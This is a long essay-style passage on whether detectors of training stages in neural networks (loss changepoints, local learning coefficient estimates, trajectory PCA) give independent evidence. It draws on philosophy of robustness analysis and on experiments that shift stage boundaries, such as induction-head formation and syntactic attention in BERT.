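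They also calculate the loss and the exact LLC of several arrangements. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon fixes three more numbers than the pentagon, two for the extra arrow and one for its bias (a constant added to the output), and each adds 0.5 to the LLC.

In ordinary training runs, the loss settled on plateaus at the predicted values, and the arrows formed the corresponding shapes. The LLC estimate jumped up whenever the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, so the two measures agreed on transitions that were also visible in the arrows. This is good evidence for the second premise of the triangulation argument, that the loss and the LLC tend to agree when a boundary is real.

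This study doesn't show how often the detectors agree when there is no boundary. The researchers didn't run a changepoint search or count false alarms, and they started one set of runs near a square arrangement to make transitions easier to see. Their theory predicts the heights of the plateaus but not when training will leave them.

The theory predicts that an ideal Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples. Sampling from the Bayesian solution showed the switch between 600 and 700. But Chen and colleagues never saw ordinary training make this switch. The Bayesian theory behind the LLC detector therefore can't establish the true transitions in ordinary training, because some of the transitions it predicts may not happen there.

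Deep linear networks have transitions with predictable times. The network learns to match a target matrix, which splits into separate patterns called modes, each with a strength s. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, start from a known result for two-layer networks without training noise. If the weights of the two layers start out balanced and the modes don't interact, the learned amount w of a mode follows an S-shaped curve:

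w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1) · e^(−2st))

The mode's tiny initial value is w₀. The mode is half learned at time ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s) and takes about 2.2/s to go from 10 to 90 per cent learned, so the network learns stronger modes earlier and faster.

With w₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 reaches 90 per cent of its final value at time 1.31, just before a mode of strength 2 reaches 10 per cent at 1.35, so the two are learned in distinct stages. Modes of strength 5 and 4 are half learned at 0.85 and 1.04, but each takes about half a unit of time to learn, so their stages largely merge. Reducing w₀ to 0.000001 doubles the time between the half-learned points of the modes of strength 4 and 2 without changing how long either takes to learn. A researcher could change the strengths or w₀ in small steps until two clear stages become one, and note where each detector stops detecting a boundary.

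As the modes become less separated, all three detectors would probably stop finding the boundaries at about the same point. When the modes are well separated, the network barely changes between them, so the loss levels off and the LLC estimate should too. The path of the outputs turns a corner because the next mode moves them in a new direction. As the modes merge, the plateaus disappear and the corner becomes rounder, so the detectors would miss the same boundaries. Medical tests can have correlated misses for a similar reason. Okkaoglu and colleagues note that the hit rate of every test may depend on how severe the disease is.

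Predictions for real training also have to account for the noise from random batches. Corlouer and colleagues found that this noise delays the learning of the modes but doesn't change their order, so the noise-free formula would date transitions too early. They extended the theory to include the noise and showed that random fluctuations along a mode are largest shortly before the network has fully learned it. Their derivation assumes that the weights stay balanced and aligned with the target's modes, but experiments without these conditions gave qualitatively similar results.

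*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* applies an LLC estimator to deep linear networks as they learn five modes one after another. The estimate rose at each drop in the loss. The loss already showed these transitions, so the LLC wasn't needed to find them, but they made a useful test.

The researchers replaced the training labels with the checkpoint's own outputs. Every checkpoint then has zero loss and sits at a minimum, so excess loss at the checkpoint can't distort the estimate. This makes the agreement with the training loss more convincing, because it can't come from a shared loss term. But it doesn't validate the estimator that Hoogland's team used on transformers, which keeps the original labels. A similar change might work for a language model, with the checkpoint's predicted probabilities as the targets. If a plateau appeared with the original labels but vanished with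 the new ones, the loss at the checkpoint would be a likely cause.

When the checkpoint's outputs are used as labels, the exact LLC in this experiment stays at 12.5 throughout training. The network as a whole acts as a five-by-five matrix, and at a typical checkpoint small changes to the weights can alter all 25 entries independently. The loss therefore curves upward in 25 directions and is flat in the others, which gives an LLC of 25/2.

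The estimate rises anyway because some of those 25 directions curve very weakly until the network learns the corresponding modes. In the earlier one-weight example, a direction with very weak curvature added almost nothing to the estimate, although its exact LLC was 1/2. The steps in the estimate thus correspond to real changes in the landscape's curvature that do not affect the exact LLC, which shows that a detector can find real transitions without measuring the quantity it is named after.

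### From toy networks to large models

No study seems to have measured how the errors of loss changepoints, LLC plateaus and trajectory PCA are correlated. The superposition and deep linear network experiments compare the loss with the LLC at real transitions, but they don't use trajectory PCA or count false alarms. A first table of joint errors would take little compute, because small deep linear networks train quickly. Targets with many modes of similar strength would provide runs without distinct stages. Kakati has released the encoders' checkpoints, so others could apply trajectory PCA to the same declines. The LLC would be harder to apply there, because part of the LeJEPA loss depends on a whole batch and isn't an average over single examples.

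Even a good table of hit rates and false-alarm rates from small networks might not apply to large ones. Hoogland and colleagues write that researchers have confirmed the link between degeneracy and development only in toy models, and they call their own transformer results preliminary. The toy networks spend long periods near critical points and then move quickly between them. In the language model that Wang and colleagues studied, abrupt drops on individual tokens occurred throughout training, so there may be few quiet periods between stages. Detectors are therefore likely to find a smaller share of the transitions in large models than in small ones, and they may raise more false alarms.

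Kakati's results suggest that a signal that works well in one setting may not work well in another. Researchers had tested many of the same signals mainly by comparing different trained models, where some predict quality fairly well. The signals were much worse at detecting a decline within a single run.

Failures in toy networks are probably more informative than successes. If two detectors make the same mistakes in a small network with clean transitions and plenty of checkpoints, their errors are unlikely to become independent in a large model. But independence in the small network may not carry over, because the large model may have kinds of gradual change that the small one lacks, and any of these could make both detectors report a transition.

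## Diversity as the power to rule out rival explanations

If large models contain kinds of gradual change that small ones lack, nobody can be sure that the detectors' errors are independent in large models. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that we should look for methods that rule out rival explanations, rather than for independent methods. On this account, a further method supports a hypothesis if we would expect its result if the hypothesis were true, but not if a particular rival that earlier results haven't ruled out were true, even if the methods are alike in every other way.

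### From pollen to powdered stone

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggled in water. These grains are unusually large and cylindrical, so Brown first thought the motion was peculiar to them. But the pollen of other plants moved too. This left the possibility that all pollen contained a sexual drive, or that all living matter contained a vital force. Brown then tried powdered minerals, and they moved as well. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, Einstein and Perrin could argue that the moving molecules of the liquid caused the motion.

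Although these experiments were far from independent, testing powdered stone was valuable because a vital force would move pollen but not stone. Testing one more kind of pollen would have added little.

To make this exact, Schupbach uses a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains a result e:

power(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if h has no bearing on e, and 1 if h makes e certain. Let E be the results so far, H the hypothesis and H′ a rival that also explains E. A new result R discriminates between them if, given E,

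power(R, H) ≈ 1 and power(not R, H′) ≈ 1

Schupbach proves that R is then almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true. Observing R therefore practically eliminates H′.

How much H gains depends on how plausible H′ was. Suppose the earlier results leave H and H′ at 40 per cent each, and everything else, which Schupbach calls the catch-all, at 20 per cent. Observing R then raises H to 67 per cent if the catch-all predicts R as firmly as H does, and to 80 per cent if the catch-all predicts R only half the time. If H had started at 75 per cent and H′ at 5, eliminating H′ would have raised H only to 79 per cent in the first case.

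A rival explanation can be compatible with the hypothesis. Molecules and a vital force could both move pollen, but accepting one explanation removes the need for the other. A change in the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, competes with a real boundary in the same way. It could bend every curve without any reorganisation, but it could also trigger one, so ruling it out removes one way for a boundary to be real. Schupbach shows that ruling out such a rival usually still makes the hypothesis more probable. If a boundary has a 20 per cent chance of being real when the learning rate explains the curves and a 70 per cent chance when it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall probability is 45 per cent. Ruling out the learning rate as the explanation raises it to 70 per cent.

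Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that probabilistic independence provides less support than people expect from agreement, but still defend it as a good account of one kind of independent evidence. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think the two accounts describe different strategies. Brown changed one thing at a time, so if the motion had stopped, the cause would have been obvious. Triangulation changes as much as possible at once to guard against errors nobody has listed. Trying several tolerances for an LLC plateau is like Brown's strategy, while comparing the plateau with a turn in the path of the outputs is closer to triangulation.

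### Does the account ask too much?

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen objects to the requirement that R be almost certain if H is true. Lehtinen argues that researchers could expect this only if the new test differs from the old ones in ways they already thought irrelevant, and then they would learn almost nothing from it.

This seems less damaging for experiments than for mathematical models. A physicist could be certain that moving molecules would shake stone dust and still not know whether the dust would move, because the existence of the molecules was in doubt. Training detectors fail the requirement because they miss some real boundaries, but they can still provide support. If a detector gives a report 80 per cent of the time under H and 10 per cent of the time under H′, that report multiplies the odds of H against H′ by eight.

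Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for Brownian motion but argues that it fails for many comparisons between models. Suppose two models of an epidemic predict that a treatment programme will end it. The programme's success in the real world can't by itself explain why a model predicted it. A full explanation also requires that both models are adequate for the question, and not just by luck.

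Schupbach's account has trouble when the models make incompatible assumptions. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had applied it to climate simulations that represent clouds differently but give the same result. Harris responds with the example of a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the crime. Two people name the same suspect, but they can't both have seen it, so the hypothesis that would explain their agreement has a probability of zero. In Room B, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer. No rival explanation predicts that a second person will answer differently, so a second answer can't rule out any of the rivals.

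Agreement in Room A is still evidence if nobody has colluded, because each additional person who names the suspect makes it more likely that the real witness is among them. Harris therefore thinks agreement can confirm a hypothesis without any explanation of why the sources agree.

Harris extends the argument to an investigator who doesn't know which room it is, which is the position of many climate scientists. This step seems too quick. A second matching answer is certain if this is Room B and everyone saw the suspect commit the crime, but unlikely if it is Room A and the first person named the suspect out of spite. The second answer therefore helps the investigator distinguish between these two hypotheses.

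The objection mostly doesn't apply to the three detectors, because they measure an actual network. A real boundary can cause a bend in a measured curve, whereas a real epidemic can't cause a model's prediction. But part of the analysis is modelling. A power law with one break and a Gaussian process make incompatible assumptions about the shape of the loss curve, so if both give a boundary at the same step, their agreement is like that of the climate simulations.

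Harris also discusses a more directly relevant objection by Ryan O'Loughlin. O'Loughlin argues that climate models differ in so many ways at once that comparing them rarely isolates a single rival explanation. Similarly, if the LLC shows a boundary and the loss doesn't, the reason could be that the LLC also depends on neighbouring weights, or it could be the sampler or the smoothing.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

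Researchers can only eliminate the explanations they have thought of. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) points out that alternatives nobody could have foreseen have defeated influential eliminative arguments. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised the related worry that when we infer the best available explanation, it may only be the best of a bad lot. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* examines three replies, two of them by Peter Lipton.

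In the earlier example, H has a probability of 40 per cent and the catch-all has 20 per cent. If the catch-all predicts every result as well as H does, the odds between them stay at two to one, so H can never rise above 67 per cent, however many listed rivals researchers eliminate.

Kakati's study of declining encoders gives a mild example. A list of rival explanations drawn up beforehand might easily have omitted the mistake in grouping the images that made the LiDAR signal look so good. Triangulation protects somewhat against such mistakes, since a wrong grouping probably wouldn't affect signals that don't use the groups. It protects much less against an unknown event inside the network, because every detector measures that network.

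### Six rivals to a training stage

Suppose an analyst finds a boundary at some step and wants to know whether it marks a reorganisation. The table lists six other explanations and shows whether each would produce a report at that step. The last column is a direct measure of internal structure, such as how much attention a head gives to the previous token. The entries follow from how the measurements work, and few have experimental support.

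| Rival explanation | Loss changepoint | LLC plateau | Trajectory PCA | Direct measure of internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk geometry | No | No | Yes | No |
| A change in the learning rate | Yes | Probably | Possibly | A change of pace, but no new structure |
| Uneven checkpoint spacing | Yes, if a gap is wide | Yes, if a gap is wide | Yes | Yes, if a gap is wide |
| Common smoothing | Yes, if the curves share noise | Yes, if the curves share noise | Only if it shares the noise too | No, if left unsmoothed |
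| A nonlinear metric | Yes for an all-or-nothing score, less often for the loss | Unlikely at the same step | Unlikely at the same step | Yes, if the measure is nonlinear |
| A gradual change cut at an arbitrary point | Yes, if its pace varies | Yes, if its pace varies | Yes, if only part of the network speeds up | No, if the measure is fine enough |

Common smoothing alone is unlikely to make detectors agree on when a stage begins or ends. Smoothing two unrelated noisy curves in the same way gives them a similar number of peaks and troughs, but not at the same steps. The peaks coincide only if the noise does too, as it would if a brief spike in the loss affected every measurement.

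Uneven spacing is harder to exclude, because a wide gap affects every measurement. Adding another detector doesn't help, but saving more checkpoints does.

A direct measure can also mislead. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer's attention using two numbers. One of them, δ, sets how strongly the first layer prefers the previous token. At the hundredth position in a text, the share of attention that goes to the previous token is

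e^δ / (99 + e^δ)

If δ rises steadily, this share does not:

| δ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |

A plot of attention would show a fairly sudden change halfway through, while a plot of δ would show a straight line. The other number, β, sets how strongly the second layer attends to earlier matches. The loss is nearly flat when both numbers are close to zero, drops sharply when they are around 1, and then flattens again. Even a steady rise in both would therefore produce a loss curve with two plateaus and a sharp drop between them. In real training, both numbers would probably rise faster where the loss is steepest, so the change might be abrupt on any scale. Plotting δ and β over training would show whether it was.

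Theory can supply a more specific test. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that learn to predict each token from the few before it. Partial solutions, which use fewer of the preceding tokens than the full solution, are nearly stationary points, where the loss has almost no slope, which explains why training slows there. If a plateau is a stage of this kind, the network's predictions should match one of these partial solutions throughout the plateau. Gradual change might bring the network close to a partial solution, but there would be no reason for it to stay there, and random-walk geometry gives no reason to expect a match at all.

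### What each pair of detectors can exclude

The loss and the LLC share more inputs than any other pair, but their agreement can still help rule out a rival explanation. If a bend in the loss seems to come only from the scale of the plot, an LLC plateau at the same step counts against that explanation, because rescaling the loss plot would not move the plateau. The plateau doesn't rule out a change in the learning rate, a wide gap between checkpoints, or a gradual change that speeds up and slows down.

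Adding the loss to trajectory PCA rules out a different rival explanation. PCA shows turns at fixed fractions of the run even for a random walk, but this effect would not bend the loss at the same steps. A turn in the path also counts against explaining a bend in the loss as a speed-up of the whole network, though not as a speed-up of only one part.

The LLC and trajectory PCA have the fewest inputs in common, and a real reorganisation could plausibly affect both. Carroll and colleagues found evidence that a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, as measured by the LLC, plays a leading role in their transformers' development. Agreement between the two detectors counts against random-walk geometry and against a fault in the LLC sampler. It doesn't rule out a cut in the learning rate, which acts on the weights that both detectors depend on and so could produce the plateau and the turn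 at the same step. The training schedule would show whether the learning rate changed at that step, and a run with a different schedule could test whether the change mattered.

An invented example shows how much each report might add. Suppose that, after a turn in the path is observed, the four explanations have the probabilities in the first row of the table below. A bend in the loss has a probability of 0.8 under a reorganisation, 0.1 under random-walk geometry, 0.9 under a learning-rate change and 0.7 under a gradual change. An LLC plateau has the same probabilities, except for 0.8 under a learning-rate change. An abrupt change in a direct measure has a probability of 0.8 under a reorganisation and 0.1 under each rival. The reports are independent given any one explanation.

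| Evidence so far | Reorganisation | Random-walk geometry | Learning-rate change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn in the path | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| And a bend in the loss | 42% | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| And an LLC plateau | 46% | 1% | 17% | 36% |
| And an abrupt change in the direct measure | 87% | under 1% | 4% | 8% |

The bend in the loss helps because it nearly rules out random-walk geometry. The LLC plateau then adds only 4 percentage points to the probability of a reorganisation, because the main remaining rival explanations predict the plateau about as well as a reorganisation does. If the analyst had used only the turn in the path and the direct measure, that probability would have reached 77 per cent.

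### When the detectors disagree

So far every detector has reported a boundary. Stegenga thinks such agreement is unusual, and gives the spread of influenza as an example of conflicting evidence. Clinicians tended to believe that influenza spreads only by close contact, because outbreaks didn't show the wide dispersion of airborne diseases and staff rarely caught it without close care of a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could be airborne. Mathematical models supported this, as did a case in which one passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane. The question affected which masks hospitals should buy. British guidance from 2007 appealed to the "balance of evidence", but Stegenga complains that it never specified what that meant.

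Stegenga distinguishes inconsistency, where methods give opposite answers, from incongruity, where their results are expressed in such different terms that it is unclear whether they concern the same hypothesis. Training detectors have both problems. Hoogland and colleagues found stages in the LLC that did not appear in the loss. An analyst can compare a change in the slope of the loss, a flat stretch in a measure of degeneracy and a turn in a path only by reducing each to a step number, which hides whether they reflect the same event.

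Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that conflicting results cause no difficulty in principle, because some of them lower the probability of the hypothesis. Researchers who can't say how much weight each result deserves should suspend judgement, but they also had no basis for calling agreement strong evidence, since that requires weights too. Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, also recommends withholding judgement when methods disagree. He argues that for scientists unsure of their methods, this has a higher expected payoff than a rule that makes them pick an answer. An analyst of training runs can usually follow this advice and mark a boundary as undecided.

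Listing the rival explanations can make a disagreement more useful than that. If the path in the example turns but the loss doesn't bend, the probability of random-walk geometry, which predicts this result, rises from 30 to 63 per cent, while that of a reorganisation falls from 30 to 14. These figures assume that the loss misses only 20 per cent of reorganisations. If it misses half of them, which is plausible because some stages are seen only in the LLC, the probability of a reorganisation barely falls, from 30 to 29 per cent. A detector that shows no change is therefore stronger evidence against a boundary when its miss rate is low, and known-answer tests could measure that rate.

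## Experiments that move a stage boundary

Known-answer tests can measure how often detectors miss a boundary, but mostly in networks far simpler than a language model. In larger networks, researchers can test a boundary by changing whatever they think causes it, retraining the network, and checking whether the boundary moves as they expected.

A boundary is less likely to pass this test by accident than detectors are to agree on it by accident. An artefact of the learning-rate schedule or the checkpoint spacing can make every detector put a boundary at step 1,000, but changing only the data would not move that boundary.

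A correct prediction supports a theory more strongly when the prediction is more precise. Suppose researchers predict that a change to the data will move a boundary from step 1,000 to somewhere between steps 1,400 and 1,600. If their theory is right, this happens 60 per cent of the time. If it is wrong, the boundary could land anywhere from step 500 to step 4,000, with uniform probability on a logarithmic scale. It would then land in the predicted range about 6 per cent of the time, so a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 9. If they predict only that the boundary will come later, the ratio is at most 1.5, because two thirds of the logarithmic range lies beyond step 1,000.

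### More rules, a later turn

Carroll and colleagues moved a stage boundary in regression transformers by changing how many linear rules, which they call tasks, the training data contained. They trained 23 networks on between 1 and 32,768 rules each, and one on an unlimited number. All 24 started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps with the same learning-rate schedule.

The turn from the general solution to the memorised one, mentioned earlier, appeared in the networks trained on 16 to 128 rules. The researchers dated this turn by the step at which the loss on sequences with new rules was lowest:

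| Rules in the training data | Step of the turn |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 24 | 3,030 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 46 | 3,300 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 90 | 12,540 |
| 128 | 14,700 |

Every network had the same learning-rate schedule and the same checkpoint steps, so neither can explain why the turn moved. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps, reaching about 0.0002 at step 3,300 and 0.0009 at step 14,700, so no single learning rate triggered the turn. Three smaller architectures showed the same trend towards later turns.

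The turn did not move smoothly, though. It came only 730 steps later with 46 rules than with 16, but 5,900 steps later with 64 than with 46. This may be because the loss on new rules had two dips, and a different one became the lower. If so, the early and late turns might be different events. Each row in the table also comes from a single run, so it is hard to say how much the timing would vary with the seed.

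Carroll and colleagues explain the delay by the Bayesian trade-off between accuracy and complexity, under which an ideal learner switches to the memorised solution when

n / log n = (extra LLC of the memorised solution) / (its advantage in loss)

For example, if the memorised solution has an LLC higher by 20 and a loss lower by 0.01, the switch comes at about 20,000 examples, or about 43,000 if the loss is lower by only 0.005. Adding rules reduces the memorised solution's advantage and should make that solution more complex, so the switch should come later.

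The measurements partly fit this explanation. The advantage in loss did shrink as the number of rules rose. The LLC of the memorised solution also rose, but it levelled off above 32 rules, so it can't account for much of the delay between 46 and 128 rules. The theory also implies that networks should eventually memorise for any finite number of rules, but those with 362 or more kept the general solution until training ended. The researchers suggest that these networks may have lacked capacity, needed longer training, or lost the ability to change. An earlier study had already found the turn to memorising, so the theory mostly explains a known pattern. It does not predict the training step at which the turn should happen.

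### Was the second measure independent?

Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points in PCA plots may be meaningless, since a random walk also produces them. They say "independent sources of information" should corroborate any such turning point. In their data, the first component closely followed the loss on the sequences they used for PCA, so it gave little information beyond the loss curve. They treat the turn in the second component as meaningful only because it coincides with the minimum of the loss on new rules.

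The loss on new rules is measured on different sequences and does not involve PCA, and a random walk gives no reason to expect it to fall and then rise. Unlike the component curves, it is affected by checkpoint spacing only in how precisely its minimum can be dated. It is therefore good corroboration against both rival explanations, the random walk and checkpoint spacing.

But both measures depend on how close the network is to the general solution, so they would change direction at about the same time even if the network moved gradually from that solution to the memorised one. Their agreement is strong evidence that the network's behaviour changed direction, but weak evidence that the network reorganised in a discrete step. The networks trained on 182 and 256 rules ended up between the two solutions, although their loss was still falling slowly.

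The LLC could have been a third source of information. The main results report it only for fully trained networks, which helps compare the two solutions but doesn't show when the turn happened. In an appendix, the researchers also estimate it throughout training for the whole set of networks. Within the range of rule counts that produced a turn, the LLC spiked near the turn for some of the smaller counts. For larger counts, the spike was weaker or absent, and the turn came close to a general fall in the LLC that affected all the networks and may have hidden a spike. So the LLC clearly marked the turn in only some of the networks, even though the turn moved by thousands of steps.

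### Changing one part of the mechanism

Changing the number of rules changes the whole learning problem, while a narrower intervention can test whether a boundary depends on a particular part of the network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tried this with the sudden improvement in how well language models use earlier text. They measured the improvement by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as induction heads formed, the gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

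An attention head finds relevant earlier tokens by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. An induction head needs keys that carry information about the token before, which an ordinary transformer can supply only with an earlier layer. The researchers let each head blend neighbouring keys:

new key at position j = s · key at j + (1 − s) · key at j − 1

Each head learned its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The improvement then appeared in one-layer models, where it normally never does, and appeared earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads cause the improvement, we would expect the first result and perhaps the second.

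This result also weakens a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues raised. In that explanation, the networks may have been learning to combine layers in general, which would have made induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. But a one-layer model has no layers to combine, and it improved anyway. However, blended keys may help a network in other ways, such as recognising pairs of words. A useful control would blend each key with the one from ten tokens earlier, which adds the same flexibility but should not help an induction head predict the next token. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

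In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) changed the training objective to intervene on attention. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and measured how well its attention heads picked out grammatically related words. This syntactic attention jumped during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

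They then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training removed both the jump in syntactic attention and the later jump in grammatical ability. Brief suppression made the attention jump earlier and larger, while longer suppression made it later and smaller, and eventually removed it. Whenever the attention jump moved, the grammar jump still came after it. There is no obvious reason why a shared measurement error would preserve this order.

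Comparing 25 other BERT runs without intervening had not revealed the connection, since those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have disrupted something closely related to syntactic attention. An equal penalty on attention between random pairs of words would help show how specific the effect is. Chen and colleagues also date a jump by picking the step where the slope increases most, so their method, like the power law with one break, finds a jump in almost any curve.

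### Sharp boundaries from smooth parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) found that an abrupt transition can depend on several parts that would each develop smoothly on their own. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from one of the same two classes, whose label the network had to predict. Accuracy was 50 per cent at first, as the networks guessed between the two labels, and then rose suddenly as induction heads formed.

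The researchers explain this with a toy model in which the network must learn several quantities whose product matters. Take three numbers a, b and c, all starting at 0.01, and let gradient descent minimise ½(1 − abc)². The slope for a is proportional to bc, which is tiny at first, so all three hardly move. Fixing some of them at their final value of 1 gives:

| Numbers still learning | Time until abc reaches 0.5 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
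|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 99 | 2.0 |
| a and b | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| a only | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The change takes about the same time in each case, but the wait before it differs. On a plot of the whole run, a change that takes 2 units after a wait of 99 looks like a jump.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a real transformer using clamping, which supplies the finished result of one computation from the start of training while the rest of the network learns. Without clamping, the sudden fall in loss took about 200,000 iterations. When they supplied the first layer's attention to the previous token, it took about 75,000. When they supplied label copying instead, there was a small plateau and then a fall lasting about 50,000. When they supplied everything needed to find the matching image, leaving only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly.

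They conclude that three interacting parts, looking back, matching and copying, produce the transition. The boundary is then real in the sense that the network's behaviour changes quickly there, but no part has to change abruptly on its own. A direct measure of one part could change gradually, or change abruptly only because the other parts had just become useful.

Changing the data gave a more specific test. Increasing the number of image classes or the number of labels delayed the transition. In clamped networks, extra classes slowed only matching, and extra labels slowed only copying. A general slowdown in training would have affected both matching and copying.

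### Moving boundaries with data

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 move boundaries through the data or the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of updates before induction heads appear is roughly

574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of texts per update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the number of texts cuts it by 23 per cent, and doubling their length cuts it by 35 per cent.

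When they converted updates to tokens, the predicted and observed figures had a correlation of 0.986. This correlation is inflated because both figures include the number of tokens per update, which varied enormously between runs. Their outcome measure is more useful for the present question because it measures internal structure on separate data, without using the loss. They tested each head on random tokens repeated twice and measured how much it attended to the token an induction head should copy.

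Another experiment varied how many training passages contained repeated word pairs. More repetition made induction heads develop faster once they had begun to form, but had no statistically significant effect on when they began. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't affect the starting point, because the correlation was −0.64 and too few settings were tested to rule out a real effect.

The same change can move a boundary in opposite directions in different setups. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a simplified task and transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore make emergence take about four times as long, not 35 per cent less time. A likely reason is that longer natural texts provide more repeated patterns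 per update, while longer contexts in a minimal task mostly make the right token harder to find. A prediction about how context length moves a boundary therefore has to specify the task.

An intervention is more informative if it delays one stage but not another. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, used a game in which potions change the properties of stones. They showed a transformer examples of what potions did and asked what another potion, or a sequence of them, would do. When the examples contained single potions, asking about longer sequences hardly changed the timing of the stages. When the examples contained sequences and the question was about a single potion, longer sequences delayed the later stages. Sequence length alone therefore doesn't explain the delay. Freezing particular layers at certain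 times also delayed the next stage.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a measure related to the LLC to choose their intervention. They sampled parameters near those of a 3-million-parameter language model and estimated how giving more weight to each token in the training data would affect each attention head. One pattern in these estimates linked certain tokens to the induction circuit. When they trained new models with more weight on those tokens, the circuit formed earlier, and when they used less weight, it formed later or not at all.

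This is evidence that sampling nearby weights reveals something about how the network develops. But many of the tokens are presumably ones that an induction head helps to predict, so giving more weight to repeated text might work equally well. Comparing the two methods would show how much the sampling adds.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted when a change to the data would matter most. If the weights sampled near a transition are split between two solutions in shares π and 1 − π, one example's influence on another gains a term proportional to π(1 − π), which is greatest when the split is even. Their small linear network learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. When the researchers removed single examples for short periods of training, the loss changed most if the removal came during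 the stage with the highest estimated influence.

Two detectors can mark a transition thousands of steps apart and both be right, if one responds to the start of the change and the other to its visible effects. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. A signal from the network's internal states crossed its critical value within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before the visible change. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, controlled the delay. Across six settings, doubling the weight decay shortened the delay by about 57 per cent, and without it none of three runs made the change. As a negative control, Yang trained a network to recognise how far images had been rotated, a task for which the theory predicted no such transition, and the signal showed none.

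### Clusters and hysteresis

A boundary that moves exactly as predicted could still be part of a gradual process, so other evidence is needed to show that the change is discrete. In *Stagewise cognitive development*, Van Der Maas and Molenaar wanted to test Jean Piaget's claim that children's thinking develops in discontinuous stages. They took their criteria from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden changes in systems whose conditions vary smoothly. These criteria include sudden spurts and test scores that form two separate clusters.

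A simple equation shows where the clusters come from. Suppose a system settles at a value x for which

x³ − 3x = a

where a is something the experimenter controls. If a rises slowly from −3, x creeps up to −1. When a reaches 2, that resting place disappears and x jumps to 2. If a then falls, x does not jump back at the same point. It stays in the upper range until a reaches −2. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. For any a between −2 and 2, the system can rest in either of two states, so runs with different starting points form two clusters with a gap between them.

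By contrast, x³ + x = a has a single solution for every a. A system that follows it can change quickly, but it has no gap and no hysteresis. We can't distinguish the two kinds of system from the timing of a boundary in a single ordinary run, however many detectors agree on it.

In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (1996), Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar applied tests from catastrophe theory to neural networks. They repeated earlier simulations in which a network learns to predict which way a balance scale will tip, a task psychologists use to study stages in children. They found no evidence of stage transitions in the networks' performance, although similar analyses of children's data had found some. The networks were much simpler than transformers, so the result is only weak evidence about language models. But it shows that a network offered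 as a model of stagewise development can fail a direct test for stages.

More recent networks have passed such tests, but for transitions that occur as researchers vary a setting, not during training. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines the effect of strengthening a penalty on large weights. Beyond some strength, the weights collapse to zero and the network learns nothing. Freshly initialised networks collapsed at a lower strength than networks that continued from one setting to the next. Near the transition, some fresh networks collapsed while others became accurate, so the results formed two clusters.

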